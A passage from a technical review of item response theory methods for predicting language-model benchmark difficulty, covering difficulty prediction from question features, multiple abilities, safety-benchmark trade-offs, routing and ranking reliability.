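| How accurate its predicted difficulties are | Rank correlation or pairwise accuracy within each benchmark | A constant and shuffled difficulties, with ties counted as half |

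A study should also specify which answers each AUC compares. Without a description of pooling, readers can't tell what the 50-question and training-compute experiments measured. Better still, researchers can publish every held-out prediction with its outcome, model and question, so that anyone can calculate the whole table.

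## Predicting difficulty when no model has answered the question

A question that no model has answered has no per-question mean, so the per-model mean becomes the baseline. A response model has to use features of the questions themselves to tell easy new questions from hard ones.

Exam boards usually avoid this problem by including new questions in live exams without counting them towards anyone's score, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. Predicting difficulty from the wording is cheaper, and researchers have tried it for decades. In 1981, Drum and colleagues predicted the share of correct answers in reading tests from surface features of the passages, questions and answer options, according to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026). A neural network made the same kind of prediction in 1995 with a mean squared error of 0.0129, or a typical error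 of about 11 percentage points.

Testing AI agents on new tasks can be very expensive. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that collecting ten results for each of 100 tasks would take about 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Their method for predicting the tasks' difficulty needs about 4 million.

### From a question to a predicted difficulty

Researchers start by describing each question with a list of numbers, called features. They then use questions of known difficulty z to find a weight w for each feature f. For a new question, they add up the weighted features and put the result into the Rasch model:

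ẑ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

p = σ(θ − ẑ)

Suppose a coding task is rated on two features, the complexity of its solution (1 to 5) and how much of the solution the description reveals (0 to 3). If the weights are 0.8 and −0.5 and b is −2, a task with ratings of 4 and 1 has a predicted difficulty of 3.2 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.7. An agent with an ability of 1.5 has a σ(0.8) = 0.69 chance of solving it, and one with an ability of −0.3 has a σ(−1) = 0.27 chance.

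Truong and colleagues use embeddings as features. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a text. Their embeddings come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and have 4,096 numbers each. Texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

Ge and colleagues use embeddings too. They give a language model the task and its reference solution, ask how difficult the task is for a coding agent, and take the embedding at the point where the model would begin its reply. They also collect 15 ratings per task. Claude Opus 4.6 rates 12 properties, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires and how precisely the description identifies the error. GPT-5.4 explores the code and rates three more, including the size of the codebase.

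The two groups also find the weights differently. Truong and colleagues fit everything jointly: they replace each difficulty in the Rasch model with the weighted sum and look for the weights that make the observed answers most likely. Ge and colleagues first fit an ordinary Rasch model, then keep its difficulties fixed and choose the weights that minimise

Σ (z − ẑ)² + λ Σ w²

This is ridge regression, in which the penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without the penalty, a regression on thousands of embedding numbers could fit the difficulties of a few hundred training tasks exactly and still predict new tasks badly.

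Ge and colleagues compared AUCs across four benchmarks and three sets of features. Joint fitting had the higher AUC in 9 of the 12 comparisons, usually by less than 0.02, so whether to fit jointly probably matters little. They write that joint fitting gave slightly lower AUCs, but their figures don't clearly support this.

Truong and colleagues report that predicted difficulties work about as well as ordinary Rasch difficulties on the training and test data of all their datasets. They conclude that the method is reliable for new questions. The match on training data is weak evidence, because 4,096 weights can reproduce any set of difficulties for GSM8K's 997 questions.

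How to interpret the match on test data depends on what they held out, which they don't specify for this comparison. If they hid single answers, the questions weren't new. If they hid whole questions, the ordinary Rasch model must have used the answers to those questions, because it can't estimate their difficulty otherwise. Matching it would then mean that the question text contains nearly all the information about difficulty, and no later study comes close to that. When Ge and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, using embeddings of the task description alone, the AUC was only 0.755, compared with 0.718 for the per-model mean.

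### New tasks on a familiar benchmark

Ge and colleagues held out a fifth of the tasks at a time on each of four coding benchmarks. They trained separately on each benchmark, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks couldn't improve the predictions. The table shows the AUC with embeddings and ratings combined, and how much of the gap between the per-model mean and the oracle the combination closes.

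| Benchmark | Per-model mean | Combined features | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 | 41% |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 30% |

SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs run faster. The features help on all four benchmarks.

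The oracle is too strict a standard, though, because its training data include the answers it predicts. This matters most when few agents have tried a task, since one answer can then change the fitted difficulty a lot. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent results that grew out of the one Krsteski and Meyer used, has results from 14 agents on SWE-bench Pro and 15 on GSO.

A fairer comparison is an ordinary Rasch model that predicts single hidden answers from other agents' answers to the same task. Measured against this model, the features close 55 per cent of the gap on SWE-bench Verified (where the model's AUC was about 0.94), 49 per cent on SWE-bench Pro (0.875), 72 per cent on GSO (0.814) and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench (about 0.925). This moves GSO from third place to first. GSO has only 102 tasks, so its percentage is uncertain, but the features may come fairly close there to being as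 useful as a dozen agents' results.

The 15 ratings did better than the embeddings on three of the four benchmarks, and combining the two added at most 0.011 to the better one's score. Part of this success may come from choices that Ge and colleagues made with the same data. They picked the embedding model that did best on SWE-bench Verified out of 17, and chose the 15 ratings from 28 candidates for their usefulness across the benchmarks. They used different random splits to choose the ratings and to test them, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

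### What the description leaves out

To find out which information helps, Ge and colleagues produced the ratings again with less material and added one source at a time:

| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (per-model mean) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Task description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + code repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
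| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

On GSO, the description alone was no better than the per-model mean, which makes sense if the description gives little more than the name of the function to speed up. The solution shows whether the speedup takes a simple change or a new algorithm. On Terminal-Bench, the description was almost enough by itself. The full prompt for that benchmark also contained its authors' label of easy, medium or hard, which may explain part of this result if it stayed in the reduced prompt.

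People who build benchmarks usually have the tests and the solution, but somebody who wants to know whether an agent can fix a new bug has only the description and the code. On SWE-bench Verified, using only the description and the code closes about 35 per cent of the gap to the oracle, compared with 56 per cent when the tests and the solution are added.

### Benchmarks without any results

Predictions are harder for a benchmark that no agent has tried, because the weights have to come from other benchmarks. Ge and colleagues trained on three of their four benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. With ratings as features, the AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. The baseline, each language model's success rate on the other benchmarks, scored 0.571 and 0.637, and the oracle scored 0.913 and 0.912.

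Some of this improvement may come from using fitted abilities instead of raw success rates, rather than from the predicted difficulties. When other tasks from the same benchmark were available, the agents' own averages had AUCs of 0.656 and 0.718. If the fitted abilities alone do about as well, the predicted difficulties add only about 0.04 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.025 on GSO. Ge and colleagues could have checked this by keeping the fitted abilities and giving every task the same difficulty, but they don't report doing so.

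Ratings also transferred better than embeddings, which had AUCs of 0.667 and 0.724. Using both was worse than using the ratings alone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also reports that, for 15 language models on 63 tasks, ratings of what each question demands predicted success better than embeddings or fine-tuned models did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. A rating such as "needs specialist knowledge" means roughly the same thing on any benchmark, while the weights for an embedding may depend on the topics and style of one benchmark.

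In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) tested embeddings on 11 of the 22 HELM datasets that Truong and colleagues used. They dropped the other 11 because the question text was incomplete, with answer options missing, for example. Their response model gives each AI model several abilities and uses a question's embedding to estimate which of them the question requires. They calculated AUC separately for each AI model, so the results depend only on how well the predictions rank the questions.

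The AUCs were high when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but mostly close to 0.5 when they came from different ones. These AUCs are 90th percentiles, so nine out of ten models scored no higher. Embeddings therefore seem to contain very little information about difficulty that carries over from one HELM dataset to another.

### Ranking tasks by predicted difficulty

Krsteski and Meyer used ridge regression to predict task difficulty, rescaled within each benchmark, across their 17 agent benchmarks. The features come from descriptions of the task, its environment and the actions available to the agent. The descriptions exclude the tests and solutions.

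| Features | Rank correlation, known benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy measures how unsure a language model is about the next token. To calculate it, Krsteski and Meyer have Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about a task. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then reads the task and the reasoning. At every token, it assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and the entropy at that point is

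H = −Σ p log p

H is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely. It can't exceed 4.6, because Krsteski and Meyer count only the 100 most likely tokens. They expect difficult tasks to produce text that is harder to predict.

Averaging the entropy over the whole text can hide one awkward condition near the end, so the full set of features also includes the entropy's spread, its trend across the text, and the disagreement between five models that read the same text. Using more models improved the predictions for known benchmarks but not consistently for unseen ones. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the models react similarly to a benchmark's phrasing and formatting.

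Truong and colleagues suggested that questions are hard when they are far from models' training text. Entropy is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model, so a rank correlation of 0.19 weakly supports this idea.

In a separate comparison of four fitting methods, ridge regression with all the features picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68 per cent of the time on known benchmarks and 60 per cent on unseen ones. On unseen benchmarks, its rank correlation averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the predictions were probably useless for some of them. A random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, had the highest correlation of the four on known benchmarks (0.475) and the lowest on unseen ones (0.130).

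The poor result for embeddings may be specific to Krsteski and Meyer's setup, which embedded Claude's reasoning about each task. *Messier* reports a rank correlation of 0.263 within benchmarks from embeddings of the task instructions, over 9,299 tasks. The correlation rose to 0.298 when the embedded text also included the correct answer and descriptions of the environment and actions.

Without the rescaling, the embeddings of the instructions in *Messier* had a correlation of 0.484, but predicting each benchmark's average difficulty already gave 0.465.

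### Broken and familiar tasks

A task is sometimes much harder or easier for agents than predicted from its description. Krsteski and Meyer subtract the predicted difficulty from the observed difficulty, measuring both in standard deviations within the benchmark. They suggest that a large positive difference may point to a faulty task, and a large negative one to a task that appeared in the agents' training data.

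They illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both bugs in the web framework Django, that OpenAI had discussed in an audit:

| Task | Problem found in the audit | Success rate | Observed difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | Description lacks necessary information | 9% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | Signs that models had seen the solution | 72% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

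Both differences have the expected sign, but the two predictions are the same, so the contrast between the tasks comes entirely from the agents' results. Sorting the tasks by success rate would have separated them just as well.

A difference of −0.56 isn't unusual either. If predicted and observed difficulty correlate at about 0.4, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and roughly a quarter of all tasks would be at least this much easier than predicted. A proper test would rank all the tasks by this difference and check whether doing so identifies more faulty tasks than using the success rates does.

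Faulty tasks are common enough to affect difficulty estimates. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59 per cent of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of all SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. Some descriptions omit requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which makes the task easier than it should be.

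A prediction based only on the description will tend to miss these faults, although they affect the fitted difficulty. This may be one reason the tests and solutions improved Ge and colleagues' predictions.

### What people find difficult

If AI models struggled with the same questions as people, benchmark builders could use human judgements of difficulty in place of model answers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. For each benchmark, they fitted a Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 AI models and compared the resulting difficulties with measures such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and answer length.

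Most of the correlations were weak. On ARC, a set of school science questions, every measure, including grade level and expert ratings, had a small positive correlation with difficulty for models. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, but the same measures had negative correlations on other benchmarks, with −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question difficult for language models differs from what makes it difficult for people.

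These reversals also help explain why difficulty predictions transfer so badly between benchmarks. A regression trained on MATH would learn that long answers mean hard questions, and would then tend to rank MMLU-Pro questions in the wrong order. This isn't a problem within one benchmark, because the regression learns from the models' results on that benchmark whether a feature makes questions harder or easier.

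*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match between people and models. The study used 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had recorded or estimated how long each task takes a person with relevant expertise. The logarithm of this time explained 81 per cent of the variation in fitted difficulty (a correlation of 0.9). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time.

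The range of tasks probably accounts for much of the disagreement. METR's tasks run from single steps on a computer to research engineering, while the questions in a benchmark such as GSM8K are all fairly similar. If the relationship Liu and colleagues found held everywhere, a benchmark whose tasks had only a fifth of the spread in log time would show a correlation of about 0.38. Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of 0.42 between log time and difficulty for 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks. Working time may also be a better measure than grade level or answer length.

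We can therefore use human working time to predict that a day-long project will be harder for an agent than a one-minute edit, but it is much less useful for ranking 500 bug fixes that would each take a programmer about an hour.

### What a prediction is worth

One way to judge the predictions is to compare them with a single agent's results. If any two agents' results on a set of tasks correlate at ρ, one agent's results correlate at √ρ with the average over many similar agents. So predictions with a correlation of 0.4, like those of Krsteski and Meyer on known benchmarks, are roughly as informative as one agent's results when ρ is 0.16. In the example with models A and B, ρ was 0.56, so one model's answers would correlate at 0.75 with the average.

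One attempt at each task takes only about 2.5 times as many tokens as Krsteski and Meyer's features. They estimate that an attempt takes about 100,000 tokens, or 10 million for 100 tasks. Benchmark builders who can run even one agent of middling ability will therefore often learn more about which tasks are hard than they could from the descriptions. They would learn much less from an agent that solves nearly all or nearly none of the tasks.

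The features of Ge and colleagues are probably more useful than this for builders who already have tests, solutions and results on similar tasks. These builders can get roughly a third to a half of the available improvement over the per-model mean before any model answers the questions, and perhaps more on GSO. For a new kind of benchmark, the evidence supports only a rough first guess.

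## What model ability adds once difficulty is known

The per-question mean gives every AI model the same chance on a question, so it is too low for strong models and too high for weak ones. Estimating an ability for each AI model should correct most of this error. Response models can also include several abilities per AI model, more parameters per question, or terms for how well a particular AI model suits a particular question. Each addition must be estimated from the same answers, so it is worth including only if it improves predictions of held-out answers.

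### One ability per agent

The new-agent test by Ge and colleagues measures the first step directly. They hid all the results of some agents and compared three sets of predictions by AUC:

| Response model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-question mean | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Difficulty plus ability, from the agent's language model and scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Oracle | 0.949 | 0.935 |

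Adding model ability to difficulty closes 80 per cent of the gap to the oracle on the first benchmark and 88 per cent on the second. With ties counted as half, it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 15 to 7 per cent on the first and from 16 to 8 per cent on the second. This gain is much larger than the 0.03 in the example with models A and B, presumably because real agents differ more in ability than A and B do.

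None of the new agents' answers were available, so these abilities were rough predictions. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the ability predicted before an agent had attempted any task was off by 0.79 on average, enough to change the odds of success by a factor of 2.2. An estimate that ignored the agent's components needed results from about ten randomly chosen tasks to become as accurate, and after about 40 tasks, knowing the components no longer helped. So even a rough estimate of an agent's ability seems to give most of the benefit of knowing it.

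The method assumes that a good scaffold helps every language model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the new-task results from the same paper. On SWE-bench Verified, predicted difficulty added 0.123 to the AUC of the per-model mean in the new-task test, while ability added 0.078 to the AUC of the per-question mean in the new-agent test. The two tests hid different answers. The new-agent test also left out agents with an unfamiliar component, and the new-task test used difficulties predicted from the task materials. A fair comparison would evaluate both means and the Rasch model on the same hidden answers, which the paper doesn't do.

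*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) comes closer, because it hid a random fifth of the answers to safety prompts in several languages and tested several predictors on them. The average for each prompt in each language, a per-question mean, had an AUC of 0.894. The full latent-trait model had an AUC of 0.939, so adding ability raised it by about 0.045. A simpler latent-trait model had an AUC of 0.887, slightly below the plain average. It appears to lack the term that lets a prompt's difficulty vary between languages. If so, knowing the models' abilities didn't make up for a cruder measure of difficulty.

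### Several abilities per model

With several abilities, the log-odds of a correct answer become

log(p/(1 − p)) = d₁θ₁ + d₂θ₂ + … − z

where each θ is one of the model's abilities and each d measures how much the question depends on that ability. Two models with the same average score can now have different chances on the same question. The HELM comparison used a simpler version, with a separate ability for each dataset, and its AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87.

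*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, derives a set of abilities from the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in total. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It produced two main abilities, which correspond roughly to general reasoning and safety. It predicted whether a model would answer a hidden question correctly with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for predictions based on the model's average on the benchmark.

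This nine-point improvement is weak evidence for the second ability. The baseline is a per-model mean, which treats all questions in a benchmark as equally hard, so question difficulty alone could account for much of the improvement. Ai2 doesn't report how well the per-question mean or a response model with one ability would have done.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares predictions that use two abilities for each AI model with predictions that use one, based on roughly a thousand models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. The two abilities were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.965. Even so, adding the second improved predictions of about 700,000 hidden answers by far more than chance would explain. The total log loss fell by 244, or only 0.0003 per answer, so the second ability is probably real but almost useless for prediction. One ability may be enough on a benchmark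 where every question is multiple choice and most test knowledge.

### Better fit and better prediction

A response model with more parameters can usually fit its training answers better, even if the extra parameters mean nothing. As a rough rule, if n AI models answered each question, adding one useless parameter per question lowers the log loss on the training answers by about 1/(2n). It also raises the log loss on new answers by about the same amount, because the parameter has fitted noise.

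We can use this rule to interpret a result from Dhar and colleagues, who measured how well the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models fitted the answers used to estimate them. Averaged over the 11 language versions of their mathematics benchmark, the log loss was 0.426 for the Rasch model and 0.389 for the other two. Adding discrimination therefore lowered it by 0.037, much more than the 0.005 expected from a useless parameter with about a hundred language models. The questions probably differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and most of the improvement should carry over to new answers. Adding a guessing parameter didn't lower the log loss further, even on the answers used to fit it.

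This is consistent with the HELM comparison, where neither extra parameter raised the AUC on hidden answers. Probabilities can improve without changing the order of the predictions, and AUC depends only on that order.

### Four parameters from seven answers

The rule also shows why small groups of AI models are a problem. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks but only 12 language models. It used 60 per cent of the answers for fitting, 20 for deciding when to stop and 20 for testing, which leaves about seven training answers per question. With n at 7, a useless extra parameter would add about 0.07 to the log loss on each new answer, although the rule is only a loose guide for so few answers.

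Their response model, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks, one to estimate each AI model's ability and one to estimate up to four parameters for each question. The fourth is a ceiling u, the highest chance that even the best model has:

p = g + (u − g)σ(d(θ − z))

A question with missing information might have a low ceiling, because no amount of ability would supply the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested one to four parameters with PSN-IRT and with four other ways of fitting the same formulas. These are the AUCs on the test answers:

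| Fitting method | Difficulty only | + discrimination | + guessing | + ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.727 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| Variational inference | 0.682 | 0.694 | 0.696 | 0.694 |
| Variational inference with a neural network | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| PSN-IRT | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.851 | 0.849 |

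The number of parameters has little effect on the AUC, never changing it by more than 0.025, and PSN-IRT does worse with discrimination than without it. The fitting method matters far more. PSN-IRT with difficulty alone has an AUC 0.15 higher than maximum likelihood with the same formula. Another neural network, with only one ability per model and one difficulty per question, had the highest AUC, 0.852.

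Part of the explanation may be that maximum likelihood gives extreme difficulties to questions whose seven or so training answers were all right or all wrong, while training a neural network with early stopping tends to keep the estimates moderate. This can't be the full explanation, because Markov chain Monte Carlo normally uses a prior that also moderates the estimates, and it reached only 0.73. The comparison includes none of the simple averages, so we also can't tell how much of the 0.85 comes from question difficulty. The 11 benchmarks were pooled, so even predictions based only on which benchmark a question came from would have scored above 0.5.

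Good predictions don't guarantee that the individual parameters are right. Zhou and colleagues refitted PSN-IRT on random subsets of the questions and found that the new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But they used the same 12 models' answers every time, so they didn't test whether the estimates would hold with other models. Agreement with the original estimates also didn't rise steadily as more questions were included. For discrimination, the correlation fell from 0.82 with 30 per cent of the questions to 0.74 with 70 per cent.

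*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four fitting methods, including PSN-IRT's, on simulated answers, where the true abilities and question parameters are known. The simulations were based on six real benchmarks and covered 18,000 conditions. The traditional methods sometimes became too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable question parameters and model rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both problems apply to *Lost in Benchmarks?*, which used only 12 models, eight of them strong and four deliberately weak. Its difficulty estimates may still be good enough for predicting answers, but its fitted ceilings and guessing rates may not be reliable enough to show that a particular question is badly designed.

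### Interactions between models and questions

Discrimination still puts AI models in the same order on every question, so it can't represent a model that is good at logic and bad at grammar. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a response model that can. It places every AI model and every question on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them from the Rasch model's log-odds:

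log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − z − distance

If θ − z is 2, a model 0.5 away from the question has a 0.82 chance of answering correctly, and one 3 away has a 0.27 chance. The fit moves a model closer to the questions it does unexpectedly well on and further from the others.

They fitted the map to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, a small version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, got 3,253 and 3,239 questions right. The totals differ by only 14, but on 2,158 questions one model was right and the other wrong.

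The results on single tasks are better evidence of interaction than the two models' 2,158 disagreements. The models would disagree on about 2,830 questions if their successes were unrelated, and they disagree less often than that because many questions are easy or hard for both. Some of the disagreements could also be luck. On adjective order, Phi got 92 per cent of 250 questions right and DeepSeek got 56 per cent. On geometric shapes, Phi got 22 per cent and DeepSeek got 56 per cent. Gaps that large on 250 questions are very unlikely to be luck.

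To test prediction, Luo and colleagues took 100 of the models and hid a tenth of their answers, and they did this ten times. Their baseline already gave each model a separate advantage or disadvantage for each of the 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map lowered the log loss on the hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332 and the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105, and the log loss fell all ten times. The log loss improvement of 0.022 per answer is about 60 times what a second ability achieved on MMLU, although the models and baselines differ. It makes sense that one ability misses more on BBH, whose tasks have much less in common than MMLU's subjects.

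The baseline already includes a good deal of interaction, so to find interaction's total contribution we would also need the Rasch model's log loss on these hidden answers, which the paper doesn't report.

Some of the interaction has little to do with skill. In one BBH task, models must work out whether a person in a story is telling the truth. One model apparently answered "Yes" every time, getting all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. Another apparently always answered "No", with the opposite result. The map puts the two kinds of question far apart, as if they tested different abilities. Once Luo and colleagues added terms for such preferences, questions with the same correct answer were much less clustered, but the remaining differences between models still improved predictions. The Yes/No preferences resemble the preference for certain answer letters that Ali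 traced to one small model.

### Why one ability fails on safety benchmarks

Giving each model a single ability score assumes that models that do well on one question tend to do well on the others. Many safety benchmarks break this assumption because of how they are scored. Some give a 1 for refusing a harmful request, while others give a 1 for answering a harmless request that only looks dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A cautious model does well on the first kind and badly on the second.

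Suppose there are equally many requests of both kinds, and two models have these chances of getting a 1:

| Model | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Permissive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The per-model mean, the per-question mean and the Rasch model all predict 0.65 for every answer, so their AUC is 0.5. Predicting from the true chances of a correct answer would give an AUC of 0.77. All of the predictable variation comes from interactions between models and questions, which overall ability and overall difficulty don't capture.

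The two-parameter model could fit this table exactly if the harmless requests had a discrimination of −1. Its single "ability" would then measure strictness, which helps on harmful requests and hurts on harmless ones. Many versions of the model require discrimination to be positive, which rules out this fit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores, or factors, that could account for the correlations between the eight abilities. This part of the study used the 134 models with a valid score on every question the researchers kept.

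One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation in the eight abilities, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The three factors were:

- **Refusal strictness.** Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones, were between −0.67 and −0.77.
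- **Truthfulness.** This had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** This factor came from two benchmarks, one of them about health. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness but didn't show the same trade-off with answering harmless requests.

A single ability with negative discriminations could represent the first factor but not the second, because a model's strictness is almost unrelated to its truthfulness. The exact number of factors is less certain, since one version of a standard test supported three and another supported two. The percentages also describe differences between the models' abilities on whole benchmarks, so we can't infer from them how much better three abilities would predict single answers.

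In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this on HarmBench alone. They used 81 language models and 398 requests, and hid a fifth of the answers in each of five rounds. The models passed 67 per cent of the time, so predicting 0.67 for every answer would give a log loss of about 0.63.

| Abilities per model | Log loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One, two-parameter model | 0.470 |
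| One, three-parameter model | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, found from the answers | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 |

Adding only a floor for each request achieves most of the improvement between the first row and the third, so comparing those two rows greatly overstates the value of extra abilities. The floor may be real, since some requests are so blatant that even permissive models refuse them, or the first fit may have gone wrong. Either way, the log loss with the floor, 0.322, is the fairer starting point, and Stewart and colleagues treat that model as the strongest version with one ability. Using three abilities reduces this log loss by 20 per cent.

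The three types were direct requests for harmful help, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Fixing the types in advance worked better than inferring them from the data, probably because 81 models are too few to infer the structure. Using more than two unlabelled abilities didn't help. *BenchMIRT* also found that the copyright requests had much less to do with safety than the rest of HarmBench, which makes sense because refusing to print song lyrics is different from refusing to write a phishing email.

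Scores on a safety benchmark can fall as models become more capable. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and the version in Ai2's collection counts a lack of that knowledge as a success. Scores on this version correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. A single ability could account for scores on both mathematics and WMDP only if the WMDP questions had negative discriminations, which the Rasch model doesn't allow.

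### Choosing a model for each query

Some services use a router, which is software that sends each user's query to one of several language models. The per-question mean can't help a router choose the most accurate model, because it gives every model the same chance of answering correctly. It might show that a query is easy enough for a cheap model, but it can't be calculated for a new query, which has no past answers to average.

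*LLMRouterBench* shows what each kind of information is worth for this purpose. It covers 33 language models and 21 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| The best single model every time | 68.0 |
| The best router tested | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
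| A model that got the query right, if there was one | 91.6 |

The per-question mean ties all the models, so using it to choose one gives the first row's result. The per-model mean always picks the best single model. Overall ability therefore adds 19 points here and difficulty adds nothing, the reverse of the HELM result. The rows below the second depend on the interaction between model and question. The best router added 4 points, slightly less than knowing the best model for each dataset would add.

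Most of the last 20 points seem very hard to reach. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best configurations were 11 to 29 points below a perfect choice of model. One of the top five looks up similar past queries and checks which models did well on them. It averaged 77.0 per cent, compared with 73.6 and 72.4 for two routers based on latent-trait models.

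Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. Between 53 and 81 per cent of the shortfall came from queries that few of the models got right. The models had fairly similar shares of the successes on those queries, but the routers kept choosing the strongest models overall.

A perfect choice of model can also benefit from lucky guesses, because with enough models guessing, one will usually be right. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark with nine models by collecting ten answers to each query and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were. About 93 per cent of the gap remained, so random variation between answers explains little of it. However, the check wouldn't exclude lucky guesses from a model that always guesses the same option, and the BBH results show that some models do something like this.

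Eight routers gained only 1.2 points of accuracy on average when they were trained on ten times as many queries and given larger, better-tuned text encoders. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need the beginning of each model's answer to predict which model will succeed.

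## What this means for scoring and ranking models

People who run benchmarks usually want to know which AI model is better and by how much, and rarely need a prediction for each answer. A response model can be good at predicting answers but bad at comparing AI models, or the reverse. In the example with models A and B, the per-question mean has an AUC of 0.87, but it can't show that A is better. The per-model mean has an AUC of only 0.55, yet it will almost always rank A above B if the benchmark is long enough.

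### Why weak predictions can give a reliable ranking

A's true average is 0.553 and B's is 0.447, a gap of about 0.11. On a single question, luck easily hides a gap of that size, but over many questions the luck mostly cancels out. An answer that is correct with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). If both models answer the same n questions, the difference between their scores therefore has a standard error of

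√((v + v′) / n)

where v and v′ are the averages of p(1 − p) over A's answers and B's answers. Both are 0.11 here, so the standard error is about 0.47/√n.

| Questions (half easy, half hard) | Standard error of the difference | Chance that A scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.148 | About 76% |
| 100 | 0.047 | About 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | Almost 100% |

Adding questions doesn't change the per-model mean's AUC of 0.55, but it makes the ranking more reliable because each score averages more answers. With 1,000 shared questions like these, a gap of less than 3 percentage points between two models could still be due to chance.

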